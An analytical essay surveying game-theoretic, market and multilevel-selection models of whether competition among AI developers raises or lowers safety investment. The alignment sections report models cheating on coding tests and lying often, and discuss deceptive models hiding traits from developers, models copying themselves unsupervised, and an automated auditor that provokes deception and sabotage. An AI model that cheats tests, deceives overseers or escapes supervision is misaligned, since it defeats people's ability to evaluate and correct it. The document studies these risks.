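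Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule. If one of three laboratories slows to the coordinated pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic, since firms in their model slow down when a rival credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up if the prize is small relative to the rest of what they have at stake.

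Higher safety spending can also lead to a faster race. When Gan raises every laboratory's safety share to 25 percent, racing laboratories increase capability research to the remaining 75 percent of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, to lower risk somewhat without slowing anyone down.

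In the model, the laboratories slow to the coordinated pace only if they share a common rule or if each publishes its capability findings immediately, so that none can get ahead. Actual releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too.

### When self-interest is enough

In Gan's model, laboratories choose a research share once and keep it, so none can reward a rival for slowing down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard *λ* of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves, advancing only as fast as the threshold.

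Restraint costs the firms growth. Racing raises a firm's own profits at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a rate *β*. If both race, their profits therefore grow at *α* − *β*, and if both pace, at *g*(*α* − *β*). With a constant hazard and a discount rate *r*, each firm's future profits, as a multiple of its current annual profit, are worth

*1 ÷ (r − g(α − β))* if both pace from the threshold, and

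*1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + λ)* if both race from it.

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

*λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)*

Firms do better by pacing when the yearly risk of disaster is at least as large as the yearly growth they give up. Suppose that *α* is 20 percent a year, *β* 10 percent, *r* 30 percent and *g* one half. Racing firms then grow by 10 percent a year and pacing firms by 5 percent, so pacing is better once the risk of disaster reaches 5 percent a year.

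| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.0 | 4.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 8% | 4.0 | 3.6 | Either |
| 12% | 4.0 | 3.1 | Pacing, but not a policy of always racing |

At a hazard of 8 percent, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it alone. If its rival will never slow down, a firm that slows gives up its lead for only a brief period of safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader in this position earns 0.3396 by slowing and 0.3448 by racing, a difference of about 1.5 percent that is enough to keep the race going.

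Always racing stops being an equilibrium above (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 10 percent a year in the example. A firm that is slightly ahead and exactly at the safety threshold then gains by slowing until its rival catches up, even if that rival never intends to slow. While the rival is behind, the leader's restraint removes the hazard for both firms.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall from 5 and 10 percent to 2 and 4 percent. But the firms in this model neither pay for safety research nor influence its speed. The model therefore explains why firms might accept delay, but not why they would fund safety staff or testing.

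### Hidden progress and distrust

A firm can keep pacing only if it finds out soon enough when its rival starts racing. Developers often have internal models more capable than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival sees nothing. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead its rival can never close, because both race at the same top speed afterwards.

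In the example above, pacing survives a lag of up to about three and a half years when the hazard is 8 percent a year, but less than eleven months when it is 6 percent. Pacing is thus most fragile when the hazard is barely high enough to justify it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track and report their internal progress.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that knowledge of rivals usually makes a race more dangerous. The difference is how often firms can act on that knowledge. Firms that choose their speed only once can use it only to judge how much safety to sacrifice, but firms that can keep adjusting their speed can also match a rival's restraint or punish a rival that shows none. Frontier developers release several models a year, so the second case is probably more realistic, at least until one of them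 gains a decisive lead.

Even so, transparency doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible, and better monitoring can at first make things worse, because a firm that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh find that very fast detection solves this problem, because each firm then knows that the other will follow almost at once.

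### Which game is it?

The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) argues that the AI race is a stag hunt when the risks are high enough, though many commentators describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each does best to hunt the stag if the other will, and a rabbit otherwise.

In the essay, each of two sides either builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or pauses. If neither builds, nothing changes. If at least one builds, both face some probability of doom. If they avoid doom, the winner takes something from the loser, and if both build, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives one side's expected payoff when winning is worth 10, losing is worth -10 and doom is worth -90.

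| Probability of doom and own choice | Other side pauses | Other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, pause | 0 | −14 |
| 5%, build | 5 | −4.5 |
| 20%, pause | 0 | −26 |
| 20%, build | −10 | −18 |

At a 5 percent probability of doom, building is better in both columns, so the sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, each does best by matching the other. The game changes when the probability of doom exceeds

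*value of winning ÷ (value of winning + cost of doom)*

which is 10 percent in this example. The commentator Hunter Ash, whom the essay quotes, objects that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 percent. By this formula, that would be right only if doom were no worse than winning is good.

A stag hunt still requires trust. At a 12 percent probability of doom, a side in this example should pause only if it is more than about 81 percent sure that the other will too. Pausing becomes risk-dominant only when the probability of doom exceeds about 18 percent. Between 10 and 18 percent, an agreement could hold, but mutual suspicion could easily undo it.

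Models of competition between states disagree on the same point. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, and finds that the two sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most growth. A report by the research organisation RAND concludes that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. But Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish country. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites work that calls the race a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint is the only sound strategy.

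Much of this dispute is about the size of the risk. Fudenberg and Koh's model is consistent with both descriptions, since racing is the better choice when the hazard is low and matching the rival is better when it is moderate. Other objections concern secrecy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the essay also quotes, thinks any arms control would be unstable because a country could too easily break out of it. That would be a serious problem even in a stag hunt, because a side that can't verify the other's pause has little reason to trust it.

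### Who bears the disaster

In the race model of Han and colleagues, a setback normally ruins only the careless team, whereas in the economists' models a disaster ruins every developer. This can weaken restraint, as can the shared setbacks that Han and colleagues also modelled, because a careful developer may still be ruined by someone else's carelessness. Restraint then depends on how much a developer can reduce the danger by slowing down.

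| Model | Who loses | What one developer's caution does to its own danger |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | The careless team | Removes it |
| Armstrong and colleagues | All teams | Reduces it only if that team wins |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | All firms, in the market or not | Reduces it if that firm wins, or if rivals slow in response |
| Gan | All laboratories | Reduces the part that its own research creates |
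| Fudenberg and Koh | Both firms | Removes it while that firm is ahead and stays at the threshold |

Fudenberg and Koh's relative optimism thus depends partly on their assumption that the leader alone sets the level of danger. If a less advanced developer could also cause a catastrophe, a leader that slowed down would gain less safety for the profits it gave up. Tan (2025) is at the pessimistic extreme, arguing in *The Suicide Region* that a catastrophe that strikes all rivals equally does not affect their choice between racing and waiting, and that the race stops only if developers bear the losses from ruin privately.

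Like the model of Han and colleagues, the economists' models of competing firms leave out harm to the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took that harm into account. An executive who fears for the lives of family and friends also has reason to slow down at a lower probability of catastrophe than the company's profits alone would justify.

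## The case that competition rewards safety

In the race models described so far, no customer pays more for a safer product. The optimistic view starts with what AI buyers want. A company that puts a chatbot in front of its own customers wants it to answer correctly and follow instructions, which may partly explain Anthropic's success with businesses.

### Customers who pay for reliability

Tsoy models this demand as a supply chain. One provider sells access to a language model to several firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies that each run a chatbot. If an agency's chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it is fined. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm can add its own safety training before the firms compete for customers.

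A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

*a + b ÷ N^β*

where *N* is the amount of safety training data behind its product, *a* is the unit cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* sets the cost of accidents, and *β* measures how quickly accidents decline as data grows. A firm adds data until the next example costs as much as it saves. Lower costs also let the firm take customers from its rivals, which gives it a further reason to invest. A cartel that maximised joint profit would ignore that gain, because one member's new customers are another's lost ones.

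The table shows the safety level *N* in an example where the products are moderately similar and doubling *N* halves accident costs. The figures come from Tsoy's formulas, scaled so that the cartel level for two firms is 100. They apply when the firms do at least some of the training themselves.

| Number of firms | Level that a cartel would choose | Level that competing firms choose |
|---|---|---|
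| 2 | 100 | 115 |
| 5 | 63 | 95 |
| 10 | 38 | 77 |

Competing firms always train more than a cartel would. Adding firms widens this gap, but it also makes each product less safe, because each firm sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents. Tsoy's finding that competition raises safety spending compares rivals with the same firms acting together, so it does not mean that ten competitors make safer products than two.

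With enough firms, the decline reverses. The provider's training improves every product, so the provider earns more from that training as it gains customers. Eventually it does all the safety training itself, and the products become safer as more firms join.

Frontier developers are the providers in this model, and the result is less encouraging for them. The provider pays nothing for accidents and gains from safety only because firms will pay a higher fee for a safer model. Bargaining leaves part of that gain with the firms, so the provider may train less than would be best even for the industry's own profits. Tsoy suggests that competition between providers would lower their fees without changing how much anyone invests. However, that suggestion comes from a brief extension in which each firm already has a provider and finds it costly to switch, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI and its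 rivals.

In this model, a firm makes its product safer by buying more data, which never delays a release. The model therefore leaves out the advantage of speed on which the pessimistic case depends. Tsoy also excludes catastrophes and considers only smaller errors, such as toxic or unqualified answers, whose cost falls on the firm that sells the product.

### Alignment tools built under release pressure

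Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, claims that the pressure to release new models has given developers a strong incentive to build better tools for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. This argument doesn't depend on customers' willingness to pay for safety. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor. An AI agent holds realistic conversations with the model being tested and tries to provoke deception, sabotage, flattery or help with misuse. A second model scores the result.

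Rinehart quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, as saying that developers finally had a measure of alignment they could work to improve. Rinehart reports that misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 while models became more capable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made progress, but xAI did not. An Anthropic researcher likewise judged most current models to be "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, but, as the title indicates, did not consider the problem solved.

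Rinehart's explanation borrows from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that a society can't know in advance what will make it safe and has to learn by trial and error. Each correction adds knowledge that makes the next one easier. On this view, a developer that stops building models also stops learning how to make them safe.

The scores show that developers can improve alignment while they compete, but they don't show that competition caused the improvement. There is no slower industry to compare with, and xAI faced the same rivals without making the same progress. Some of the gains also corrected recent problems. Leike recalls in *Alignment is not solved* that several early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) behaved worryingly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on coding tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied often. If developers adopted that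 training quickly because rivals were doing so, competition helped cause the problem they later reduced with new tools.

A single score can also mislead, because a developer trying to improve it may fix only the behaviour that the audit provokes. Rinehart accepts that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Leike's warning that a solvable problem still needs people to do the work.

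### Developers as breeders

Hendrycks expects competition to produce selfish AI because natural selection usually produces selfish organisms. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that the result depends on who does the selecting. Dogs and wolves both meet Lewontin's conditions for selection, but breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from reproducing, and most breeds became docile.

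Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test, today's AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which models to train, copy and release. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that both count as selection, but argue that the difference matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.

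In their view, competition between companies doesn't change this as long as customers, regulators and courts punish dangerous products. They point to commercial aviation, which became safer while airlines competed. Boudry extends the argument to rival states in a plain-language version of *The Selfish Machine*. He writes that a government may want killer robots, but not ones that turn on their makers.

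Boudry and Friederich argue that developers can make informed choices about their models even though they understand little of what happens inside them, just as breeders changed plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because breeding sometimes went wrong. They mention potato varieties that turned poisonous.

Deception is a harder problem because a model that understands how developers choose between models could hide the traits they want to remove. Boudry and Friederich reply that a model would already have to be selfish to do this, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that natural selection could be responsible only if selfishness built up over many generations of models without developers noticing and correcting it. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, but it offers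 developers little protection. As they acknowledge, deceptive AI could still cause a catastrophe even if natural selection didn't produce it.

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to animal breeding, and they quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". This is the main limit of their comparison, because developers can select only for behaviour that their tests reveal, and a developer in a hurry tests less. Boudry grants that rivals may be tempted to release dangerous and untested products. The argument therefore weakens the case that competition produces selfish machines, but it leaves open whether competition reduces safety investment.

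Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. A military could keep full control of an AI's reproduction and still breed it for lethality. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "go feral" by copying themselves without supervision, and compete for money and computing power, selection could well favour the selfish ones.

### When repeated gambles ruin careless firms

Competition can also favour safety when accidents destroy the firms that cause them. Suppose that a safe firm grows by 25 percent every year. A careless firm of the same size grows by 50 percent, but each year it also has a probability *p* of an accident that wipes out 90 percent of its value. On average, the careless firm's value is multiplied each year by

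*1.5 × (1 − 0.9p)*

This is more than the safe firm's 1.25 until *p* reaches about 18.5 percent. However, growth compounds, so a firm that loses 90 percent of its value must then grow tenfold just to recover. Over many years, accidents happen in a fraction *p* of them, and the careless firm's typical yearly growth factor is

*1.5 × 0.1^p*

This falls below 1.25 once *p* exceeds about 7.9 percent. Between the two thresholds, the careless firm grows faster on average but typically falls behind.

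At a risk of 15 percent, for example, the safe firm grows about 800-fold in 30 years. The careless firm grows about 2,500-fold on average, but only about 19-fold in the median case. A few lucky firms with hardly any accidents account for the high average. The table shows how often the careless firm is ahead.

| Years since the start | Chance that the careless firm is ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
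| 5 | 44% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 30 | 15% |

The safe firm therefore needs time. If the first year decides who wins a lasting monopoly, the careless firm has an 85 percent chance of being ahead then. Investors could help by funding the safe firm in its early years, while it is behind, but they might prefer to back its rival.

Rare disasters offer even less protection. At a risk of 1 percent a year, the careless firm typically grows by 47 percent a year, almost as fast as if accidents never happened. Even if an accident destroyed the firm, little would change at first, because nine in ten careless firms would still go a decade without one.

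Limited liability weakens the penalty as well, because a company's owners can lose only what they invested. If an accident does ten times as much damage as the company is worth, its victims bear most of the loss. New investors may also rescue the company. If a rescue limits its loss to half its value, the careless firm typically stays ahead until the risk reaches about 26 percent. An investor who holds shares in many careless firms earns close to their average growth if their accidents are independent. This investor gains by funding careless firms at any risk below 18.5 percent, even though most of them will do badly.

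Repeated gambles put a careless firm at a disadvantage when it alone bears the losses, but this protection disappears when the losses fall on everyone. If each accident wipes out 90 percent of both firms' value, the careless firm's value still rises 20 percent a year relative to the safe firm's, however often accidents happen.

### When competition leaves ethics unchanged

Some developers are careful because their owners or managers care about harm to strangers, even when that harm costs the company nothing. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, find that under certain conditions the intensity of competition has no effect on these scruples, despite the usual worry that competition makes them unaffordable.

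Suppose that a safety measure adds $1 to the cost of each subscription, that buyers don't care about it, and that the owners value the harm it prevents at $1.20 per subscription. Adopting it is worth 20 cents per subscription to them, whether they sell a thousand or a million. In general, a firm chooses the level of ethical conduct *a* at which

*αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)*

The left side is the value the firm places on the good done by slightly better conduct, per unit sold. The right side contains the extra cost of producing that unit and the price cut needed to keep its buyer. If buyers value ethical conduct, *φ′* is negative because they will pay more for it. No term in the equation depends on how many rivals the firm has.

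When competition is stronger, a firm that raises its price to pay for good conduct loses more customers. But it also makes less profit on each customer, so losing one reduces its profit by less. Dewatripont and Tirole show that these effects cancel exactly if the firm can adjust its price freely and if both its moral concern and the cost of acting on it grow in proportion to its sales. Some experiments on ethical products fit this prediction.

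AI development doesn't satisfy these conditions well. Testing a model costs about the same whether one million people use it or a hundred million. Suppose that testing costs $100 million and that preventing harm is worth $1.20 per user to a firm's owners. If two firms split 200 million users evenly, testing is worth $120 million to each, so both test. If four firms split the same users evenly, it is worth only $60 million to each, so none do. In this example, the decision to test depends on the number of firms, and fiercer competition between two firms wouldn't change it as long as each kept half the users.

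Prices are not always flexible. Many chatbots have free versions, and a developer can't easily cut a price below zero. A firm that can't attract customers with a lower price has to offer them something else. Dewatripont and Tirole find that when prices are fixed, stronger competition improves conduct if buyers value ethics, but worsens it if buyers benefit from unethical conduct.

The most ethical suppliers are also limited by the need to break even. If competition has reduced the profit on each subscription to 50 cents, a firm that adds the $1 safety measure without raising its price loses 50 cents on every sale. Its owners might accept that loss to prevent harm, but the firm would close unless someone subsidized it. It can therefore afford only part of the measure.

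When buyers benefit from unethical conduct, every supplier's conduct approaches that of the least ethical one as competition becomes very intense. Dewatripont and Tirole call this a race to the supplier ethical bottom. A single profit-seeking entrant can lower ethical standards in a market that previously had only non-profit suppliers. The scruples of workers and investors still matter, though, because people who accept lower pay or returns from an ethical firm reduce its costs.

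Ethical buyers don't fully solve this problem. Ponthière and Stevens (2024), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, consider a market where buyers value good conduct and firms must break even. In the most competitive case, a firm's conduct reflects only its buyers' values, not its owners'. Ponthière and Stevens also doubt that people fully express their moral concerns when they shop. If people don't, even firms that respond perfectly to demand will behave less ethically than their customers want.

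### Safety that the buyer notices

Much of the optimistic case therefore depends on whether buyers notice safety and want it. Buyers are likely to care more about failures that would hurt them than about failures that would hurt others, as in Rönn's example of self-driving cars.

| Failure | Who suffers | What buyers are likely to reward |
|---|---|---|
| A travel agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice | The agency and its customers | Fewer errors |
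| A coding agent deletes a client's files | The client | Better control |
| A chatbot flatters a user into a bad decision | The user | Sometimes the flattery |
| A model helps someone plan an attack | The victims | Little, and some prefer fewer refusals |
| Thieves steal a poorly guarded model and misuse it | The public | Almost nothing, since they can't see the security |

Tsoy's model covers the first two rows, where rivalry could well raise safety investment. Rinehart's evidence spans the table's rows. Petri tests for sabotage, which customers would pay to avoid, but also for flattery, which they may enjoy, and for help with misuse, which mainly hurts outsiders. A fall in the overall score could therefore reflect some improvements that developers made because customers wanted them and others that they made out of conscience or fear of regulation.

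The best reply to this distinction is that one investment can protect both groups. An agent that reliably follows its instructions is more useful to a client and less likely to harm strangers by accident. Research into why models deceive their users may also help developers prevent more dangerous deception. This overlap gives developers a commercial reason to do a good deal of safety work, but the overlap ends when the client wants the harm or doesn't mind it. Better control then makes the agent more dangerous to others, as with Hendrycks's agent that breaks the law and avoids getting caught.

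Even buyers who care about strangers can reward a careful developer only if they can identify it. Dewatripont and Tirole assume, for their main result, that buyers can do this. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, assume instead that buyers see only an industry's average conduct. A firm that behaves better then bears the whole cost, but it raises the average only slightly and shares the benefit with all its rivals. With five equal firms, each gets a fifth of the reward a monopolist would get.

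In one version of Baland and Ferroni's model, with the buyers' concern and the owners' conscience both set at 1, a monopolist chooses an ethical level of 1.41 and each of five competitors chooses 0.77. As the number of firms grows, the level approaches 0.62, which owners would choose out of conscience even if buyers didn't reward it. The model doesn't require firms to break even, and in a very competitive market that requirement could lower the level further.

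## The case that competition between groups decides

A careful firm may lose ground to rivals in its own industry, but if its care improves the whole industry's reputation, it may also help that industry gain on a less careful one. A practice can therefore lose ground inside every group and still become more common overall, because the groups where it is common grow faster. Biologists call this multilevel selection, meaning selection that acts both on the members within each group and on the groups themselves.

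In the 1960s, V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that cooperation evolves because groups of cooperators are fitter than groups of selfish individuals, as *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* recounts. This early version of the idea left out competition within groups. Selfish members of a cooperative group benefit from cooperation without contributing, so they multiply faster than the cooperators. Whether cooperation spreads depends on which effect is larger.

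### Two blocs of ten firms

Suppose that two blocs, which could be countries or alliances, each contain ten AI firms of equal size. Eight firms are careful in bloc A and two in bloc B. Each year a careful firm grows by a factor of 1 + *bx* and a careless firm by a factor of 1.2 + *bx*, where *x* is the careful share of the firm's own bloc, so carelessness always adds 0.2 to a firm's growth factor. *b* measures how much every firm gains from belonging to a careful bloc, perhaps because foreign customers trust its products or because its firms share safety research. The table shows one year with *b* = 1.

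| | Bloc A | Bloc B | Both blocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful share at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Growth factor of a careful firm | 1.8 | 1.2 | |
| Growth factor of a careless firm | 2.0 | 1.4 | |
| Total size, from 10 in each bloc | 18.4 | 13.6 | 32 |
| Careful share after a year | 78% | 18% | 52.5% |

Careless firms outgrow careful ones in both blocs, but the careful share of the whole industry rises because bloc A, the more careful bloc, has grown to 57.5 percent of the industry.

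The Price equation separates the two effects. The version in the example of Careful and Hasty had a single term for differences in growth. Harré gives a version that splits this term in two:

*average growth × change in careful share = covariance of growth and careful share between blocs + average covariance of growth and care within blocs*

In the example, the covariance between blocs is 0.072 and the average covariance within them is −0.032. When each is divided by the average growth factor of 1.6, the first raises the careful share by 4.5 percentage points and the second lowers it by 2.

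The two effects cancel when *b* is about 0.56. With growth factors of this form, careful firms gain overall when

*b ÷ c > 1 + (variance within blocs ÷ variance between blocs)*

where *c* is the growth that a careful firm gives up, here 0.2. The variances measure how much firms differ in carefulness inside a bloc (0.16) and how much the blocs' careful shares differ from each other (0.09). The benefit must therefore be about 2.8 times the cost. If the blocs were identical, no benefit would be large enough.

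The benefit also has to stay inside the bloc. If bloc A's care helped all twenty firms equally, for instance by preventing an accident that would turn customers everywhere against AI, bloc A would gain no advantage over bloc B. With the same average growth as before, the careful share would fall from 50 to 47 percent. Much of the harm that safety investment prevents would likewise affect all firms.

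Even when the benefit stays inside the bloc, careful firms' gain is temporary. If the same growth factors apply every year, the careful share peaks at about 60 percent after six years, drops below half after twelve and reaches about 26 percent after twenty. By the twelfth year bloc A makes up more than 97 percent of the industry, so it has almost no careless bloc left to outgrow, while careless firms keep gaining share within it. Careful firms can keep their advantage only if something renews the differences between blocs, for example if they leave to form their own bloc or if bloc A expels its careless members.

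### How many groups, and how separate

Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of Cooperation by Multilevel Selection*, built such renewal into a model. Members of a group play a cooperation game, and those with higher payoffs reproduce faster. A group that reaches its maximum size can split in two, and one of the halves then replaces a random other group. If splits are rare and the game has only a small effect on reproduction, selection favours cooperation when

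*b ÷ c > 1 + n ÷ m*

Here *b* is the benefit of a cooperative act to another member, *c* is its cost to the one who performs it, *n* is the maximum group size and *m* is the number of groups. A lone cooperator first has to take over its own group, which is unlikely, especially in a large group. Its group then has to replace the others, and competition between groups has more effect when there are many groups.

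For AI, *b* would be what one firm's precautions are worth to other firms in its bloc, *c* the sales or time the firm loses by taking them, *n* the number of firms a bloc can hold and *m* the number of blocs. With 20 blocs of three firms, *b* would need to be only 1.15 times *c*. With two blocs of ten, it would need to be six times *c*, and probably more, because the formula is an approximation for many groups. Six is higher than the 2.8 in the earlier example because that example starts with blocs that already differ greatly and looks only one year ahead.

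Blocs of AI firms don't split and replace one another. The nearest equivalent is probably one country adopting another's rules after seeing the other country's industry succeed.

Movement between groups makes cooperation harder to sustain because careless habits can enter a careful group from outside. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how separate groups must be. It models creative workers who use AI either for suggestions or to do most of the work. Handing over the work improves a person's results immediately but reduces the variety of ideas from which the group learns. In a population without groups, this habit takes over. In simulations with three groups, restrained use of AI spreads to everyone only when more than about 90 percent of the encounters in which people copy habits are reserved for members of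 the same group. AI companies are unlikely to be that separate, since they hire one another's staff and study one another's products. Countries may come closer to that level of separation, especially if they restrict foreign technology.

### Rules that restrain competition inside a group

Harré applies multilevel selection to companies that use AI agents. His extended Price equation has separate within-group terms for people and for AI agents, and terms for how each affects the other. The distinction matters because AI agents can adapt in milliseconds, while people adapt over days or weeks and a company's rules change over months or years. Agents that exploit a gap in the rules can therefore spread long before anyone closes it. One of Harré's examples is a scheduling algorithm at Amazon that gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart. The shifts complied with company policy and improved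 some measures of efficiency, but absences and safety incidents increased, workers protested, and the company eventually abandoned the system.

Rules can weaken selection inside a group. Harré takes his rules from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied communities that manage shared resources such as fisheries. She identified eight features of lasting arrangements, including clear boundaries, monitoring and penalties that increase with repeated offences.

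Harré works through the penalties in a prisoner's dilemma. Each offence carries a penalty of *λk*, where *k* is the number of earlier offences and *λ* sets the severity. Cheating gains a player 1 whatever the other does, just as cutting testing gained a developer 1 in the game between developers A and B. At a severity of 0.4, the penalties for the first three offences are 0, 0.4 and 0.8, so each is still worthwhile on its own, but the fourth brings a penalty of 1.2 and is not. Harré adds that a player who looks ahead may stop sooner, because every offence increases the penalty for later ones. This leniency suits a fishery, which can survive some cheating, but is much less suitable for frontier AI if a single careless release could cause a catastrophe.

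In Harré's model, a set of rules spreads among firms when the value of the cooperation it produces, minus the cost of monitoring and enforcement, exceeds what the alternatives offer. Informal retaliation between colleagues may therefore spread instead of an elaborate compliance system, even if the compliance system prevents more harm to outsiders.

The lobster fishery in Maine is Harré's clearest example of competition between groups. Fishers from each harbour form a gang that defends its territory. They first warn an intruder, then interfere with the intruder's traps, destroy gear and finally exclude the intruder from the area. Gangs that cooperate and conserve their lobsters catch more in the long run. This depends on lobsters mostly staying where they are, so that a gang keeps the benefit of its restraint. An AI developer that prevents a catastrophe can't keep the benefit to itself. Harré's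 cases illustrate how rules can support cooperation, but they don't measure whether AI companies with such rules outgrow those without them.

### Cooperation inside competing firms

Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018) provide better evidence in *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*. They tested whether competition between firms makes the people in them more cooperative. They measured this by whether people say that others can generally be trusted, an answer that earlier experiments had linked to people's own trustworthiness.

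Francois and colleagues began with 614 American workers surveyed in 2004. Those in industries less dominated by the 50 largest firms were more trusting, even after allowing for differences in the workers' backgrounds and jobs. But trusting people might choose such industries, so they also looked at a change workers had not chosen. From the 1970s onwards, American states lifted restrictions on out-of-state banks at different times. Credit became easier to get and more new firms entered the market. The share of people who trusted others then rose by an estimated 1.6 percentage points a year, although the increase was visible only from the fourth year.

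German surveys from 2003, 2008 and 2013 tracked the same people, 6,447 in all. Workers who moved to a more competitive industry tended to become more trusting, and the effect was larger for bigger changes in competition. On average, trust hardly changed among those who stayed in the same industry.

In a laboratory experiment in Paris, participants played 19 rounds in pairs, with a new partner each time. In every round each person received 10 euros and chose how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally, so each euro contributed returned only 75 cents to the person who gave it. For about half of the participants, a pair received its pot only if it had contributed at least as much as a rival pair.

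| | No rival pair | Rival pair |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) contribution at the start | About €2 | Just under €5 |
| Typical contribution in later rounds | Falling to under €1 | Mostly above €6 |
| Participants who said afterwards that people can be trusted | 51% | 67% |

In an interview with his university, UBC (*Outside competition breeds more trust among coworkers*), Francois said that employers who fail to get such cooperation will probably lose out to those who succeed. That would be selection between groups, but no pair in the laboratory went out of business. The rival changed the incentives there, because giving nothing now risked losing the whole pot. Participants also seem to have learned from what they saw, since generous contributions increased trust equally whether they came from a partner or a competitor.

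A group may not need a rival to cooperate more. Jordan (2016), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, found that paying a group only if it reached a fixed target increased cooperation as much as competition between groups did. If the same is true of AI developers, a safety standard that every firm must meet could increase cooperation among them as much as a rival bloc would.

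The Paris pairs also competed on equal terms. In a follow-up trial registered as *Competition and Trust* (Francois, 2021), the researchers planned to give some groups a handicap of 10 or 50 percent and expected this to weaken the effect. A developer far behind the leader is more like the handicapped groups than the original ones.

These results are hard to apply to AI mainly because colleagues can cooperate for purposes other than safety. Staff who trust one another may report flaws sooner, but they may also work longer hours to release a model before a competitor does. Competition between firms favours whichever kind of cooperation helps the firm.

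### Which groups matter for AI

Firms form a group in the relevant sense only if they do more than share a category. Ellis (2013), in *Multi-Level Selection in Biology*, gives the example of buffalo, which are only an aggregation when they wander around separately but can form a defensive ring against lions when they live as a herd. Ellis builds on the philosopher Samir Okasha's distinction between selection that changes how common a trait is among members and selection among the groups themselves. The two-bloc example counts firms, but one could instead count countries and ask whether those with strict AI laws become more common. This could happen even while careless firms multiply elsewhere.

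A company made up of teams is the most familiar kind of group. A team that delays its product to fix a flaw bears much of the setback, while the whole company benefits by keeping its reputation. Senior managers can reward that team, and companies compete hard enough for the rewards to matter. But this protects outsiders only when harm to them also hurts the company.

An industry body can give its members a shared reputation, as bodies in nuclear power and chemicals have tried to do. In Baland and Ferroni's model, when buyers can see only average conduct, each firm gets a small share of the reward for its own care. A body that admitted only careful developers would raise that share by separating its members' reputation from everyone else's. A body that admitted every frontier developer would have no rival to outgrow, so the between-group term of the Price equation would disappear. It could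 still help by enforcing rules on its members, but not through competition between groups.

Countries are more promising in one respect, because a government can make all firms under its law behave alike. If every firm in bloc A is careful and every firm in bloc B is careless, selection can't favor careless firms over careful ones inside either bloc. Bloc A then grows by 1 + *b* and bloc B by 1.2, so bloc A wins once *b* exceeds 0.2, compared with 0.56 when the blocs were mixed. Enforcement inside a group can therefore help careful firms more than a larger benefit would. However, selection among countries is weak, especially when so few have frontier developers, and a firm that dislikes one country's law may be able to move to another.

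Alliances of countries could try to reserve some benefits of careful AI development for their members by sharing chips, research or market access only with those that follow common safety rules. This would make care more profitable for members even when its main benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, reaches everyone. But an alliance could just as easily reserve its chips for members that help it win a race.

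### Rival states and a single planet

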